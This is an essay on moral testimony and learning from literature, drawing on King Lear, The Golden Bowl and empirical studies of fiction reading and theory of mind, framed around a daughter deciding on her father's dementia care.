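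It is also doubtful that the two parents have different concepts. One says that love sometimes means letting a child fail, and the other says it never does. They seem to be disagreeing, and in fifteen years the second parent may well admit that the first was right. If they had different concepts, they would be talking about different things, like two people arguing over a "bank" when one of them means the river. Murdoch's word "deepening" suggests that people can grasp the same thing better or worse. Jamieson also reports that, for Murdoch, someone who asks whether a person loves her is still bound by some public rules, or she would be asking about something else.

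Mason could answer that the label makes little difference to the hearer, who fails to get what the speaker knows either way. It does make some difference, though, because other people can improve a poor grasp of a shared concept but might never be able to acquire a concept that belongs to one life.

Mason's strongest candidate for a truly private concept is from James Joyce's story "The Dead". At the end, Gabriel Conroy resolves to set out on his "journey westward", which he associates with Ireland, his wife and the boy who once loved her. Drawing on Mark Hopwood, Mason thinks the phrase may mean something nobody else could share. That may be right, and Hopwood admits that readers are left wondering what exactly Gabriel intends. But Hopwood still understands a good deal about the journey, and because Gabriel is fictional, all of that understanding came from reading.

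People can often learn the history behind someone's use of a word by being told it. Suppose the daughter's father says that moving him would be a betrayal, and she thinks he is exaggerating. Then her aunt tells her that he once promised to bring his own mother home from hospital, but she died on the ward. The daughter has not lived through that, so "betrayal" will never mean to her quite what it means to him, but she now understands much better what he is accusing her of.

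Mason largely allows for this. Mason's argument applies only to pure moral testimony, and Mason thinks people may be able to create shared concepts by exploring a situation together in conversation. A long memoir falls between pure testimony and this kind of conversation. The reader can't contribute, but she does more than accept a verdict, because she follows one person's use of "love" or "duty" through hundreds of situations and can see it change.

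Reading might therefore deepen a concept in some of the ways that living does. M improved her concept by reflecting, without any new facts, and a reader can do the same. The daughter might think that love rules out lying until she reads about a son who used to tell his mother every evening that her husband was dead, and then stopped. Living still has an advantage, because a real person can surprise the daughter at any time, while the mother in the memoir does only what her son wrote down. People's own failures of courage also probably shape their idea of it by the time they are forty.

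### People who have suffered the wrong

Sliwa complains that Hills's account of moral understanding can't explain why firsthand experience is so important to such understanding. Several philosophers think that experience matters most to the people who are wronged. In *First-Personal Moral Testimony* (2020), David Borman argues that each of us is best placed to judge our own interests, so we should accept claims from others such as "that's demeaning to me". In one of his examples, as Chamberlain reports it, Native Americans are better judges than others of whether "Redskins" is an offensive name for a team.

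Pearlman and Williams, in *Why You Ought to Defer*, make a narrower claim about members of groups that face oppression. Their example is a restaurant with a mermaid or an alien on the door of its all-gender toilet. A non-binary person tells the owner that the sign is harmful but gives no reason. Pearlman and Williams think the owner ought to believe this if the owner has good grounds to think the speaker knows more about the matter and no strong reason to doubt the claim. Ignoring the speaker would also be disrespectful, given how often people have ignored such testimony. Even an owner who remains unconvinced should usually take down the sign, though stronger considerations can outweigh the duty.

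They also think the owner could not learn to see the harm by reading personal narratives, however many. They quote Laurence Thomas, who says that no amount of imagination can give a person the stamp of someone else's experiences and memories. Thomas is right, but requiring that stamp sets a very high standard. Cath's silver-standard knowledge also falls short of it, yet may be enough to make someone wince at a sign.

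Chamberlain broadly agrees with Pearlman and Williams, and offers a more modest example. When he was teaching philosophy in an English prison, a man he calls Nick told him it was a real injustice that he and the other prisoners had gone years without being offered a boiled egg. Chamberlain believed him, though he still can't fully explain the injustice and suspects the kitchen had sensible reasons. He thinks something trivial to him could be humiliating on top of everything else prisoners put up with, and that he would never have thought of this himself.

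This is why Chamberlain thinks Borman's view is too even-handed. Men who lose jobs to women and the women who get them both know what their own experience is like, but he would trust the women about whether this is unjust, because they know from experience how one exclusion adds to another. Jones, whom Borman follows here, thinks people need only have richer experience of certain moral problems, whether through their social position or by choice.

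Nick's testimony is excellent evidence that years without an egg are demoralising, but weaker evidence of injustice, which also depends on what the kitchen could reasonably have done, and he may not know that. Chamberlain accepts that trust can be misplaced. If Peter's housemates kept accusing only non-white applicants of sexism, Peter should investigate before believing them. Chamberlain wants philosophers to start by trusting people in Nick's position and then examine the claim with them. He doesn't expect Nick to have his reasons ready, because people often feel that something is wrong long before they can say why.

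Jamieson's best example of this is sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women struggled to explain what was being done to them. They worked it out by talking to each other, with hardly any help from philosophers. Jamieson takes a case from Alice Crary in which a boss keeps inviting a woman for drinks and she puts him off with light-hearted excuses. An investigator who doesn't consider the boss's power over her may mistake the excuses for flirting, while one who understands it can see why she didn't simply refuse.

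The investigator doesn't need to have been harassed to see this. People with firsthand experience had to find the pattern first, but others could then learn to recognise it from their descriptions. Similarly, Chamberlain counts people who love someone with Down syndrome among those who understand how wrongly others judge such lives, although they don't have the condition themselves.

The daughter's father can no longer explain much. If she has read an account by a woman with early dementia who hates it when nurses call her "sweetheart", she may notice the word on her next visit and look at his face to see whether it bothers him. But she would need a great many such remarks to cover everything that could upset him, and nobody will have written about some of it. Reading would help her more if it also made her more observant in general, and Martha Nussbaum thinks novels can do this.

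## Literature as a source of moral learning: the arguments

People claim other benefits from novels besides becoming more observant. Some say a novel taught them a truth about life, others that it changed their idea of loyalty or let them feel what it is like to be somebody else. These are different kinds of learning, and each would need different evidence to show that it had happened.

Shakespeare's play *King Lear* is a good example because it is partly about where an old man should live. Lear divides his kingdom between Goneril and Regan, the daughters who flatter him, and disinherits Cordelia, who refuses to. He plans to stay with the other two in turn, bringing a hundred knights. They soon find him too much trouble, bargain the number of his knights down to none, and let him walk out into a storm.

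The woman deciding about her own father's care could get four things from the play:

1. A moral statement, such as "people who flatter you may not love you". This would be knowledge of a fact. She would have learned it if the play had given her a good reason to believe it and she hadn't believed it before.
2. A sharper concept. She already knows the word "loyal", but the play might help her apply it. She would then sort new cases more accurately, including cases without kings in them.
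3. Practice in attending to a particular person. This would be a skill, and it would show in what she noticed about her father when nobody had told her to look.
4. An imagined experience, with its emotions. She might gain some silver-standard knowledge, in Cath's sense, of what it is like to depend on one's children. The test would be whether her idea of it matched what people in that position report.

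### Morals small enough to quote

Jerome Stolnitz thought very little of the moral statements drawn from literature. In his 1992 article *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art*, he compares them with undisputed truths such as the inverse square law and the date of Caesar's assassination. He remarks that some people believe in science, religion and history, but nobody has ever heard of "artistic believers".

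*Literature and Truth* (Vidmar 2019) sets out and replies to an argument against learning from literature. The argument's main example is *Pride and Prejudice*. A reader could conclude that pride and prejudice kept two attractive people apart in Regency Hertfordshire, but that only summarises the plot. If she leaves out the time and place, she gets "Stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart", which is about the real world but tells her little she didn't already know. She can't tell from the novel whether this is true of all attractive people, most, or a few. Nor can she use the novel to confirm it, because Austen invented the couple.

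Vidmar suggests that readers could treat such statements as hypotheses. Emma Bovary's affairs show one thing an unhappily married woman might do, which gives readers another possible explanation of how real people behave. Vidmar also thinks this counts as learning from literature even if readers could have learned the same thing elsewhere. Someone can find out that there is no milk by opening the fridge or by asking her sister, and the information is equally useful.

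A hypothesis isn't much use unless someone tests it, but the daughter can test hers. *Lear* might make her wonder whether her father hears the words "care home" as a sign that she has stopped loving him. She can ask him, or make a point of being affectionate before she next mentions it. His reaction will be evidence about whether the idea is right, so the play doesn't have to provide any.

A reader would be worse off if she took a maxim straight from the page. In *Against Ethical Criticism*, Posner (1997) asks whether *King Lear* teaches people not to put themselves in their children's power. He thinks that would be bad advice. Old people who insist on controlling their own property attract con men and dishonest attendants, so they would do better to depend on their families, despite the risk that a child will mistreat them as Goneril mistreats Lear. Tzachi Zamir, whom Vidmar quotes, has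 a better use for such plays. Edgar shows that a child can forgive a parent, and Cordelia shows that a child may be unable to tell a parent he is loved. Zamir thinks readers should let these characters' voices inform their thinking about what they owe their parents, without simply following any of them.

Even a platitude can be useful at the right moment. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a story may vividly remind people of something they know but are tempted to ignore, and so help them act on their beliefs. Posner unintentionally provides an example. When a long-winded lawyer talks into the lunch hour, Posner sometimes thinks of the lines in Pope's *The Rape of the Lock* where hungry judges hurry to sign a sentence, "And Wretches hang that Jury-men may Dine". He presumably already knew that judges shouldn't let hunger affect their rulings, but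 the couplet comes to mind when he is hungry, and a principle of judicial ethics might not.

Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen object in *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994) that a work's value as literature doesn't depend on the truths it conveys. Lamarque restates the argument in a review of Gregory Currie's book *Imagining and Knowing*. Lamarque says a critic who finds the theme "hope springs eternal" in one work and "hopelessness prevails" in another sees no contradiction to resolve. The critic asks how well each work develops its theme, and would look absurd waiting for psychologists to settle which theme was true before giving a verdict.

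Lamarque and Olsen don't deny that people can learn from fiction. But if they are right about how critics work, a book's reputation is weak evidence of its accuracy, so the daughter can't assume that *Lear* is right about old age just because it is a masterpiece.

### Who is loyal in *King Lear*?

Page notes in *Literary Appreciation and the Reconfiguration of Understanding* that philosophers used to approach the question mainly by looking for true statements in literary works. Many defenders of literature now emphasise skills and understanding instead. Noël Carroll, for example, holds that art generally teaches people how to apply the maxims and concepts they already have to concrete cases. In *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002), he describes how a novelist can assemble characters who have a virtue to different degrees, so that readers compare them and get clearer about what the virtue involves.

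*King Lear* works this way for loyalty. The Earl of Kent tells Lear that he is making a terrible mistake. Lear banishes him, but Kent comes back in disguise to serve him. Goneril's steward, Oswald, does whatever she wants, and as he dies he asks his killer to deliver her letters. If loyalty meant doing what one's master wants, Oswald would be the more loyal of the two. Few readers will accept that, so they have to work out what Kent has that Oswald lacks. The daughter might come to think she can oppose her father without being disloyal to him.

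Carroll's approach avoids much of Stolnitz's criticism. "Loyalty is not the same as obedience" may be trivial, but a person can agree with it and still be as bad at spotting loyalty as Peter was at spotting sexism. Shakespeare's characters also don't need to be real, because a reader can practise applying "loyal" to an invented steward just as a student can practise grammar on invented sentences.

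However, the exercise is easier than it looks, because Kent is likeable and Oswald is unpleasant. Currie and colleagues warn that authors can make an outlook attractive by giving it to attractive characters, which is no reason to accept it. Readers may be responding to the characters' charm when they think they are judging their loyalty. A harder test would include a charming flatterer and a rude but faithful character, and ideally readers would have to judge them before the author did. Shakespeare also lets the audience hear what his characters are plotting. But when a care home manager tells the daughter that her father will be happy there, she has to work out for herself whether the manager is more like Kent or Oswald.

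### Maggie Verver closes her eyes

Nussbaum is most interested in this harder task of working out what is happening in a particular situation. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she argues that some novels belong to moral philosophy, and her main example is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*. Maggie Verver, a rich young American, marries Amerigo, a penniless Italian prince. Her friend Charlotte, also poor, marries Maggie's widowed father. Maggie discovers that Amerigo and Charlotte are lovers. She wins her husband back without a scene and arranges for Charlotte to be sent away.

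In *Literature and Ethical Theory*, Nussbaum (2003) returns to a scene near the end of Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*. Charlotte is showing visitors round the gallery, and her high, quavering voice betrays her anguish. Maggie watches Charlotte, then her own father, who turns away with tears in his eyes, and her husband, who wanders through darkened rooms to be alone with his thoughts. Then Maggie kneels at her window seat and buries her face so that she doesn't have to see how completely her husband is reduced to waiting for her.

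Maggie has spent much of the novel learning to see the people around her accurately, without a manual for what to look for. Nussbaum compares her to an actress who has to improvise her part. Now Maggie recognises that love also requires her not to see too much, which Nussbaum calls a "merciful closing of the eyes". She would have gone wrong here if she had followed a rule such as "pay close attention to other people". Similarly, the daughter may need to watch her father closely for signs of fear but look out of the window while he struggles with his buttons.

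James rarely explains what such moments mean, so his readers have to work it out along with Maggie. Nussbaum concludes that the novel both represents moral deliberation and "incites it", and that the reader's own attention is a valuable moral activity. She also thinks it is easier to practise through reading, because we are biased in our own lives. The daughter, for example, will have to do her father's laundry if he stays at home, but she has no stake in whether Charlotte goes to America.

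This is the best reason to think a novel could train a person's perception. But James, like the memoirist who mentions her father's shaking hand, has already noticed the details for his readers, so they mostly practise interpreting them.

Posner doubts that readers of *The Golden Bowl* even learn to interpret the characters correctly. He thinks a reader could reasonably find Maggie insufferable, side with the lovers or see the prince as a gold-digger, and that nothing in the novel pushes readers to choose between these views. He suspects James was more fascinated by a lurid family arrangement than concerned with morality. He also points out that Nussbaum, in a later essay on treating people as objects, criticised Maggie and her father for treating their spouses like fine antique furniture.

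The variety of readings doesn't refute Nussbaum, because people can practise attending to a situation even if they disagree about it. But a reader, unlike a trainee who misreads an X-ray, has no supervisor to correct her. If Maggie is really hiding from what she has done to Charlotte, a reader who admires Maggie's mercy has practised making a mistake. Discussion with other readers would help, and so would the kind of critical thinking that apparently changed Nussbaum's mind about the furniture.

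Nussbaum accepts much of this. She says readers need ethical theory as well as novels, because everyday thinking is already full of poorly thought-out theories and because literature can corrupt. For every reader who learns from Faulkner or Dickens to embrace people with mental disabilities, she expects dozens to pick up crude stereotypes of them from other fiction. She limits her claims to a few works she loves and others like them. Posner complains that she chose the novels in her later book *Poetic Justice* because they agreed with her, so they illustrate her moral views rather than shaping them.

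Posner's other evidence is about people who read a lot. Germany was famously cultured, but that did not protect it from Hitler. Professors of literature don't seem to lead better lives than anyone else. Oliver Wendell Holmes was probably the best-read judge in the history of the US Supreme Court, yet he upheld compulsory sterilisation with the remark that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". None of this shows what these people would have been like without books. Still, if decades of reading great novels reliably made people much wiser, the effect would probably be noticeable in professors of literature.

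Posner also says that "empathy is amoral", since a demagogue or a seducer needs to understand people too. This is a good objection to the claim that literature makes people better. It is a weaker objection to the claim that literature helps with wisdom, because good judgement may require insight into other people even if that insight is not enough. Posner himself distinguishes the two claims and grants that literature contains psychological insights.

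### Trying out a life in imagination

Gregory Currie has argued on both sides of this debate. In the mid-1990s, he argued in *The Moral Psychology of Fiction* that fiction helps people decide what is worth wanting. When people wonder whether to pursue a goal, they can imagine having reached it and see how they and others would fare. Currie writes that "Imagination trades reliability for risk". Actually pursuing one goal after another would be a more reliable test, but it would do a lot of damage.

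Currie thought that fiction could improve the imagining. A novelist can work out a more complicated situation than most people could invent, and can include the parts they would rather leave out. With Kind's scaffolding, people have to build an unfamiliar experience for themselves, whereas a novelist builds some of it for them. For instance, the daughter might like to think of herself as someone who would never put her father in a home. Left to herself, she will imagine reading to him by the fire. A novel about a woman who keeps her father at home for two winters may also include the night he doesn't recognise her and the friends who stop ringing.

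Currie also thought that fiction could affect what people value. On the account he considers, to value something is to want to want it. An addict who values being free of drugs may not want to give them up, but he wants to want to. Fiction can invite him to imagine being more committed to giving them up and flourishing as a result, which may strengthen the desire he wishes he had. Currie thought that imaginative involvement played no comparable role in learning facts, because a reader who accepted whichever facts seemed most desirable in a story would form many false beliefs.

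But the same thing could happen with values. If an author makes a new life look attractive, the addict may want it more, whether or not it would suit him. Currie admitted that people often can't tell whether they have imagined something adequately. By 2020, when he published *Imagining and Knowing*, this worry had become much more important to him.

### Currie changes his emphasis

In the book, Currie mainly asks what evidence there is that readers learn. He doesn't deny that they sometimes do, but he thinks philosophers have mostly relied on feeling that they have learned something. According to Lamarque, Currie finds no evidence about how the experiences readers imagine compare with those people actually have in such situations. Currie and colleagues later add that even a reader who goes through the same experience in real life and thinks "the novel was right" may be misremembering what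 she had imagined.

McGregor (2020), in another review of *Imagining and Knowing*, replies that people who have had an experience can check a description of it. A veteran of Guadalcanal could read James Jones's *The Thin Red Line* and say whether it resembles the fighting there. This seems right, and carers often make such checks when they recommend books to each other. But the veteran would be checking only the novel's accuracy. To check what a reader has learned from it, someone would also have to ask her what she now thinks combat is like and show her answers to the veteran.

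Fiction might also make people overconfident. Novelists can tell readers what a character is thinking, so fiction offers what Currie calls an "easily won certainty" about other minds. Real people's thoughts are harder to find out, and someone used to fictional minds may overestimate how well she understands her father's. John (2021), in a review of Currie's *Imagining and Knowing*, welcomes much of the book but strongly disagrees with parts of it. She wonders whether she might be one of the "mentalizing couch-potatoes" of whom Currie complains, who would rather understand characters in soap operas than do the hard work of understanding each other.

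Currie suggests that readers may only be pretending to learn from fiction. They already pretend, in a sense, that they are reading about real people. They may also pretend that the story is teaching them about life, and drift in and out of this pretence without fully realising it. Someone who finishes *Anna Karenina* feeling that she now understands desire may have that feeling only as part of the pretence. Lamarque isn't sure how committed Currie is to this idea. But he thinks the first part of Currie's book makes learning from fiction look doubtful before Currie gets to any evidence, because it separates imagined beliefs and emotions so sharply from real ones. If audiences feel only "quasi-pity" at a tragedy, Lamarque questions whether anyone needs training in that feeling.

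However, people can learn while pretending. Some children who play shop get better at giving change. The suggestion does explain how a reader could sincerely report a great insight without having had one, and it makes her report weaker evidence that she did. Whether practice in a pretended situation carries over to real ones probably depends on the skill, and an analysis of the concept of pretending can't settle it.

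Currie also doubts that novelists are reliable guides to psychology. He says that critics who praise a novelist's psychological truth hardly ever argue for it, and that people seldom state an author's views on love precisely enough to refute them. Currie and colleagues give the example of another moment that Nussbaum admires in *The Golden Bowl*, when Maggie and her father are reaching an understanding and he pictures her as a kind of sea creature. James may have got this exactly right, but there seems to be no way to check whether real fathers and daughters reach an understanding like this. His late style is also so demanding that readers may have little attention left to ask whether the scene is plausible, although one study found that difficulty of style made no significant difference to what readers believed.

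The film *Fail Safe* (1964) purports to show how the United States could attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons by accident. Experts could compare the film with the real controls on those weapons, and it is now widely accepted that the film misrepresented them. But the example also supports learning from fiction, since people who want to know what might go wrong with a plan have to make up a story about it rather than wait for it to go wrong.

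### What would count as a check?

Brian Boyd, in *Learning from Fiction?*, thinks that Currie overestimates science and underestimates fiction. Scientists value bold ideas that later discoveries may overturn, so science is not just a set of reliable methods. Fiction has no peer review, but audiences test it against their well-developed intuitions about people. Critics and rival storytellers test it too. Joyce challenges Homer, and David Sloan Wilson wrote *Atlas Hugged* to challenge Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. Boyd also expects fiction to be biased towards cooperation and thinks people have learned from that bias over many thousands of years, though he doesn't think all fiction does good.

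Audiences seem able to catch certain mistakes, especially about people like themselves. Widows, for example, will probably object to a novel that portrays a widow's grief unrealistically. But audiences are much worse at catching mistakes they share with the author. Vidmar mentions *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Gone with the Wind* as novels that contradict each other. Both were hugely popular, though they can't both be right about slavery. Currie agrees with Lamarque that the practices of literature aren't designed to take truth seriously, which is a problem for Boyd if critics are supposed to check whether what novels convey is true.

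Another reply is that learning from literature takes time. Currie complains that it seems rude to ask someone who claims to have learned a lot from *Anna Karenina* what exactly she learned. In *Book Symposium*, Schellekens responds that this is like asking a friend what she learned in 1998 when one really wants to know about her formative years. Schellekens thinks people learn from decades of reading, from connections between books, and from combining what they read with what they have lived through. They may gain a better way of organising what they already know.

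Currie answers that slow effects can still be measured. Nobody can detect the harm done by one cigarette, but researchers know something about the harm done by smoking one to four a day. He also suggests that novels might maintain some capacities without improving them further, just as regular meals keep a person from becoming weak but don't make her steadily stronger.

McGregor complains that Currie never says what good evidence would look like. If researchers test people straight after they read a story, the effect may be too small to matter. If they wait years for a larger effect, so much else will have happened to the readers that the cause will be hard to identify. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to measure wisdom, whether it comes from reading or from experience.

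Currie replies to Schellekens that learning from a book differs from learning by reading it. He learned how little talent he has for recursive functions by trying to read a textbook that was too hard for him, but the textbook deserves no credit for this. The distinction matters for judging how good *Anna Karenina* is, but it matters less to the daughter, who would be wiser if she noticed her own impatience while reading about somebody else's, whether or not the novel deserves the credit.

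In their 2024 chapter, Currie, Ferguson and others argue for a looser standard of what counts as learning. Someone who used to think the earth was flat and now thinks it is a sphere has learned something, even though it isn't quite a sphere, and Currie and colleagues see no reason to hold novels to a higher standard. They add that people also use plenty of rhetoric when they try to change each other's moral views in ordinary life. A reader can at least put a novel down and think about it, which is harder to do in the middle of a conversation.

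### True stories

Memoirs, biographies and histories seem to escape some of these objections, because the events in them happened. If a memoirist's father settled into his care home within a month, then at least one father did, whereas a novelist may have a father settle that quickly only to suit the plot. The daughter should clearly prefer her hundred accounts to a hundred novels for finding out how such decisions tend to turn out. Posner sees no reason to think that literature is a more direct way to learn about human beings than history, science or dealing with actual people. Even when defending fiction, Currie thought textbooks were better for facts.

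Stolnitz's complaint about quantity also applies to true stories, since a memoir about one father doesn't show how many others are like him. True stories are also much more trustworthy about events than about motives. Currie and colleagues discuss Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies*, a novel about the fall of Anne Boleyn. A reader can reasonably conclude from it that Boleyn was tried and executed for treason, because historical novelists usually keep to the major events. She has less reason to conclude that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel makes her. But the records don't establish what Boleyn was like, so a biographer would also have to speculate, or say less. A memoirist knows more about her own motives than any historian could, but she also has more reason to misdescribe them.

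Readers also don't reliably adjust for the difference. Currie and colleagues describe an experiment by Prentice and Gerrig in which people who thought a story was fiction were more likely to accept its false claims, such as that mental illness is contagious, than people who thought the story was true. People may read less critically when they know that something is made up.

Vidmar thinks literature offers something historical accounts lack, because novels such as *Beloved* and *A Passage to India* present events as the people involved experienced them. But she also mentions slave narratives, many of which are true accounts by people who had been enslaved. The advantage she describes therefore comes partly from telling events from the viewpoint of the people involved, which a memoir can also do.

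Fiction has a clearer advantage over memoir when the people who have an experience can't write about it. The daughter can look for an account by someone in the early stages of dementia, but not by someone in the late stages. A novelist can imagine an evening from the father's side, with a strange woman in the kitchen who keeps calling him Dad. The novelist's mistakes are also hardest to correct here, because the people who know what late dementia is like can no longer describe it. The daughter should probably treat such a scene as one of Vidmar's hypotheses and see whether it helps her understand her father.

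Novelists can also be frank. A woman writing a memoir about her father may leave out the month when she hoped he would die before the money ran out, because her brothers will read it. A novelist can give that thought to a character without hurting anyone. Several of the hundred writers may have had the same thought and left it out, which would make their true accounts misleading in a way that a novel is not.

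Finally, a novelist can change one thing and keep the rest. She can give two sisters the same father and different tempers, or tell the story once with the father at home and again with him in care. A memoirist can't do this, because she lived through only one version. Invented cases may therefore be better than real ones for practising Hills's abilities or Carroll's comparisons. The daughter could use memoirs to find out what tends to happen and novels to practise thinking about why people act as they do. Novels will help her in this way only if practice on invented people makes readers better at understanding real ones, which psychologists have been trying to test.

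## Does reading fiction change readers? The experiments

Kidd and Castano (2013), in *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind*, reported that people who had just read a short piece of literary fiction were better at telling what others were feeling. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel, and the daughter relies on it whenever she tries to read her father's face. They claimed only a temporary improvement, but if one story could do this for an adult, a lifetime of novels might do a great deal.

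Kidd and Castano ran five experiments, comparing literary fiction with nonfiction in the first and with popular fiction in the others. According to CultureCase (2014), a research digest from King's College London, 356 people took part in the fifth experiment. Each read one story or nothing. The literary stories included one by Alice Munro, and the popular ones included a detective story by Dashiell Hammett. Kidd and Castano expected literary fiction to work better because its characters are complicated and often behave unexpectedly, so readers have to figure them out. Popular fiction depends more on plot.

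Afterwards the participants took a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, which has 36 photographs of people's eyes. For each photograph, the participant picks the word that best fits the expression from four options, such as "irritated", "comforting", "bored" and "playful". In the fifth experiment, people who had read a literary story got about 1.25 more photographs right than people who had read a popular one.

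Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, give two reasons to doubt that a short piece of literary fiction makes adults better at reading faces. Adults have been reading faces all their lives, so it is unclear why one story would help. The statistics were also a little suspicious. In three of the four comparisons with popular fiction, the difference was close to the usual threshold for significance, at which chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. If the effect were real and the experiments were large enough to detect it, more of the results should have been well past the threshold.

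### Trying to repeat it

Three research groups then tried to get the same result with 792 people. *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero and colleagues, 2016) reports that readers of literary fiction did no better on the eyes test than people who read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?* (Samur, Tops and Koole, 2017) reports four more experiments, with 1,006 people in total, and no effect in any of them.

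Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) also tested Kidd and Castano's result. For *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, they repeated 21 experiments that the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015. They wrote down their methods in advance, showed them to the original researchers, and planned for enough participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Thirteen of the 21 results replicated, but Kidd and Castano's did not, even with 714 participants.

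Kidd and Castano objected that Panero and colleagues had included people who couldn't have read the texts. When they removed participants with unrealistically short reading times, and those who had skipped a test of reading habits, the literary group did score higher than the popular fiction group. In *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves theory of mind*, Panero and colleagues replied that even this reanalysis didn't reproduce the original pattern of results.

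Van Kuijk and colleagues' own experiment shows how much can depend on such exclusions. They repeated the fifth experiment and, like Kidd and Castano, excluded anyone who averaged less than 30 seconds a page. Among the remaining 393 people, the literary group was ahead by 1.46 photographs, slightly more than in the original. Members of the same team had already analysed the same data under somewhat different rules, mainly by excluding anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any single page, and found no effect. The stricter rule seems better, since each page had about 1,200 words and nobody can read that many in 30 seconds.

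This also complicates counting successes and failures. FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists four failures, one mixed result and one success. But the success and one of the failures come from the same data, collected by van Kuijk and colleagues and analysed in these two ways. The mixed result comes from Kidd and Castano's *Reading literary fiction and theory of mind* (2019), which reports three new experiments with methods registered in advance. One succeeded, and they judged the other two too imprecise to count for or against the effect.

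Castano still thinks the effect is real. In *Fiction and Social Cognition* (2025), he lists several successful replications and answers the failed ones by citing his and Kidd's criticism of Panero and colleagues' methods. He also reports that literary fiction has more complex vocabulary and syntax than popular fiction, which he thinks may help explain its effects. But this may be a problem for him, because scores on the eyes test depend heavily on vocabulary. An hour of reading literary fiction might raise scores by making readers more careful about the differences between words, without making them any better at reading faces.

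Even a reliable improvement on this test would be only modest evidence that fiction helps people notice what matters, because each photograph is already cropped to the eyes and the right word is among the four options. When the daughter's father pushes the brochure away, she has to notice that he is frightened without being told where to look or given words to choose from.

### Seventy experiments together

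A single experiment can mislead by chance, so researchers combine many of them in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to the more precise results. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) reports two meta-analyses. Co-author Gregory Currie's philosophical doubts about learning from fiction were partly doubts about the evidence. The first meta-analysis covers 70 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned about 11,000 people to read fiction or do something else. These experiments yielded 371 effects on empathy, knowledge, moral thinking and other outcomes.

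On average, reading fiction had a small positive effect (g = 0.14, 95% interval 0.06 to 0.21). Here g is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured relative to how widely individual scores spread, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the fiction reader would have the better score about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if reading made no difference. On the eyes test, an effect of this size would raise the average score by a little more than half a photograph.

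The size of the effect depended on what the comparison group did. It was 0.23 when they read nothing and 0.10 when they read nonfiction, so part of the benefit seems to come from reading anything at all. It was 0.31 when they watched fiction, but only 14 of the 371 effects came from that comparison, so it is weak evidence that the daughter should choose the novel over the film.

Wimmer and colleagues' second meta-analysis covers 114 studies of how much fiction people have read in their lives. It gives correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Their main estimates for each outcome, with 95% intervals, are as follows:

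| Outcome | Effect of being assigned fiction (g) | Correlation with lifetime fiction reading (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.16 (0.07 to 0.24) | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.15) |
| Understanding mental states | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) |
| Judgements about other social groups | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.35) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15) |
| Moral thinking | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Knowledge | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.32) | not estimated |
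| General cognitive ability | not estimated | 0.26 (0.22 to 0.32) |
| Verbal ability | not estimated | 0.43 (0.35 to 0.50) |

In the experiments, only empathy and the understanding of mental states improved by enough to rule out chance. But the intervals overlap a great deal, and Wimmer and colleagues found no significant differences between outcomes, so the experiments don't show that fiction affects empathy and moral thinking differently. Fiction may have a very small effect on moral thinking, or none.

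The estimate of 0.14 may also be too high. The average effect was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.04 in unpublished ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Such a gap could arise if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, although two other checks for this bias found little sign of it. In 44% of the comparisons, people rated themselves, and someone who has just read a moving story may feel more empathetic without having become so. On the other hand, Wimmer and colleagues say they may have underestimated some effects because they ignored any tests that people took before reading.

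Most of the experiments were much too small. A typical one had about 50 people in each group, which gives it an 11% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. A single experiment is therefore weak evidence, whether it found no effect or a surprising one.

The meta-analysis also can't rule out that fiction does harm. Only about a fifth of the effects concerned undesirable outcomes, such as prejudice. Wimmer and colleagues had to leave out many experiments in which readers picked up false beliefs from stories, because those experiments had no comparison group that didn't read fiction.

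### Books, monkeys and a cherry tree

The experiments most relevant to moral judgement have mostly been disappointing. In *The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition*, Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022) gave 340 people a short piece of fiction, a true story or a factual text without a story. They then tested another 104 people, who had a week to read a whole book of one of these kinds. This design is better than most because it can separate the effect of a story from the effect of its being made up, which might help a reader choose between novels and memoirs.

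Besides giving the eyes test, the researchers tracked participants' pupils while they watched people describe sad events, asked them what some animated triangles were thinking, and tested how readily they associated themselves with moral words. The kind of text made no difference to any of these, either after the short text or after the book, even a week later. But the book experiment had only about 35 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

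Wimmer, Friend and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Fictional Narratives to Improve Social and Moral Cognition*, tested whether a story's narrative point of view affects readers' social or moral thinking. Some participants read a story in the first person, while others read it in the third person, with or without access to the main character's point of view. In two experiments, with 258 and 262 people, the version made no difference to either. This is some evidence against the idea that fiction is instructive because readers see events through a character's eyes, at least when they read one short story.

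How people read may also matter. In an experiment by Johnson and colleagues, described by Wimmer and colleagues, people told to picture the events of a story were over three times as likely to help someone afterwards as people reading for entertainment. Wimmer and colleagues also describe a study by Koopman of texts about grief. Both a literary story and a plain true account increased empathy more than a factual text did, and readers of the true account were the most likely to help. Both results fit the idea that reading teaches people more when they do some of the work themselves. Koopman's result gives no reason to prefer novels to memoirs.

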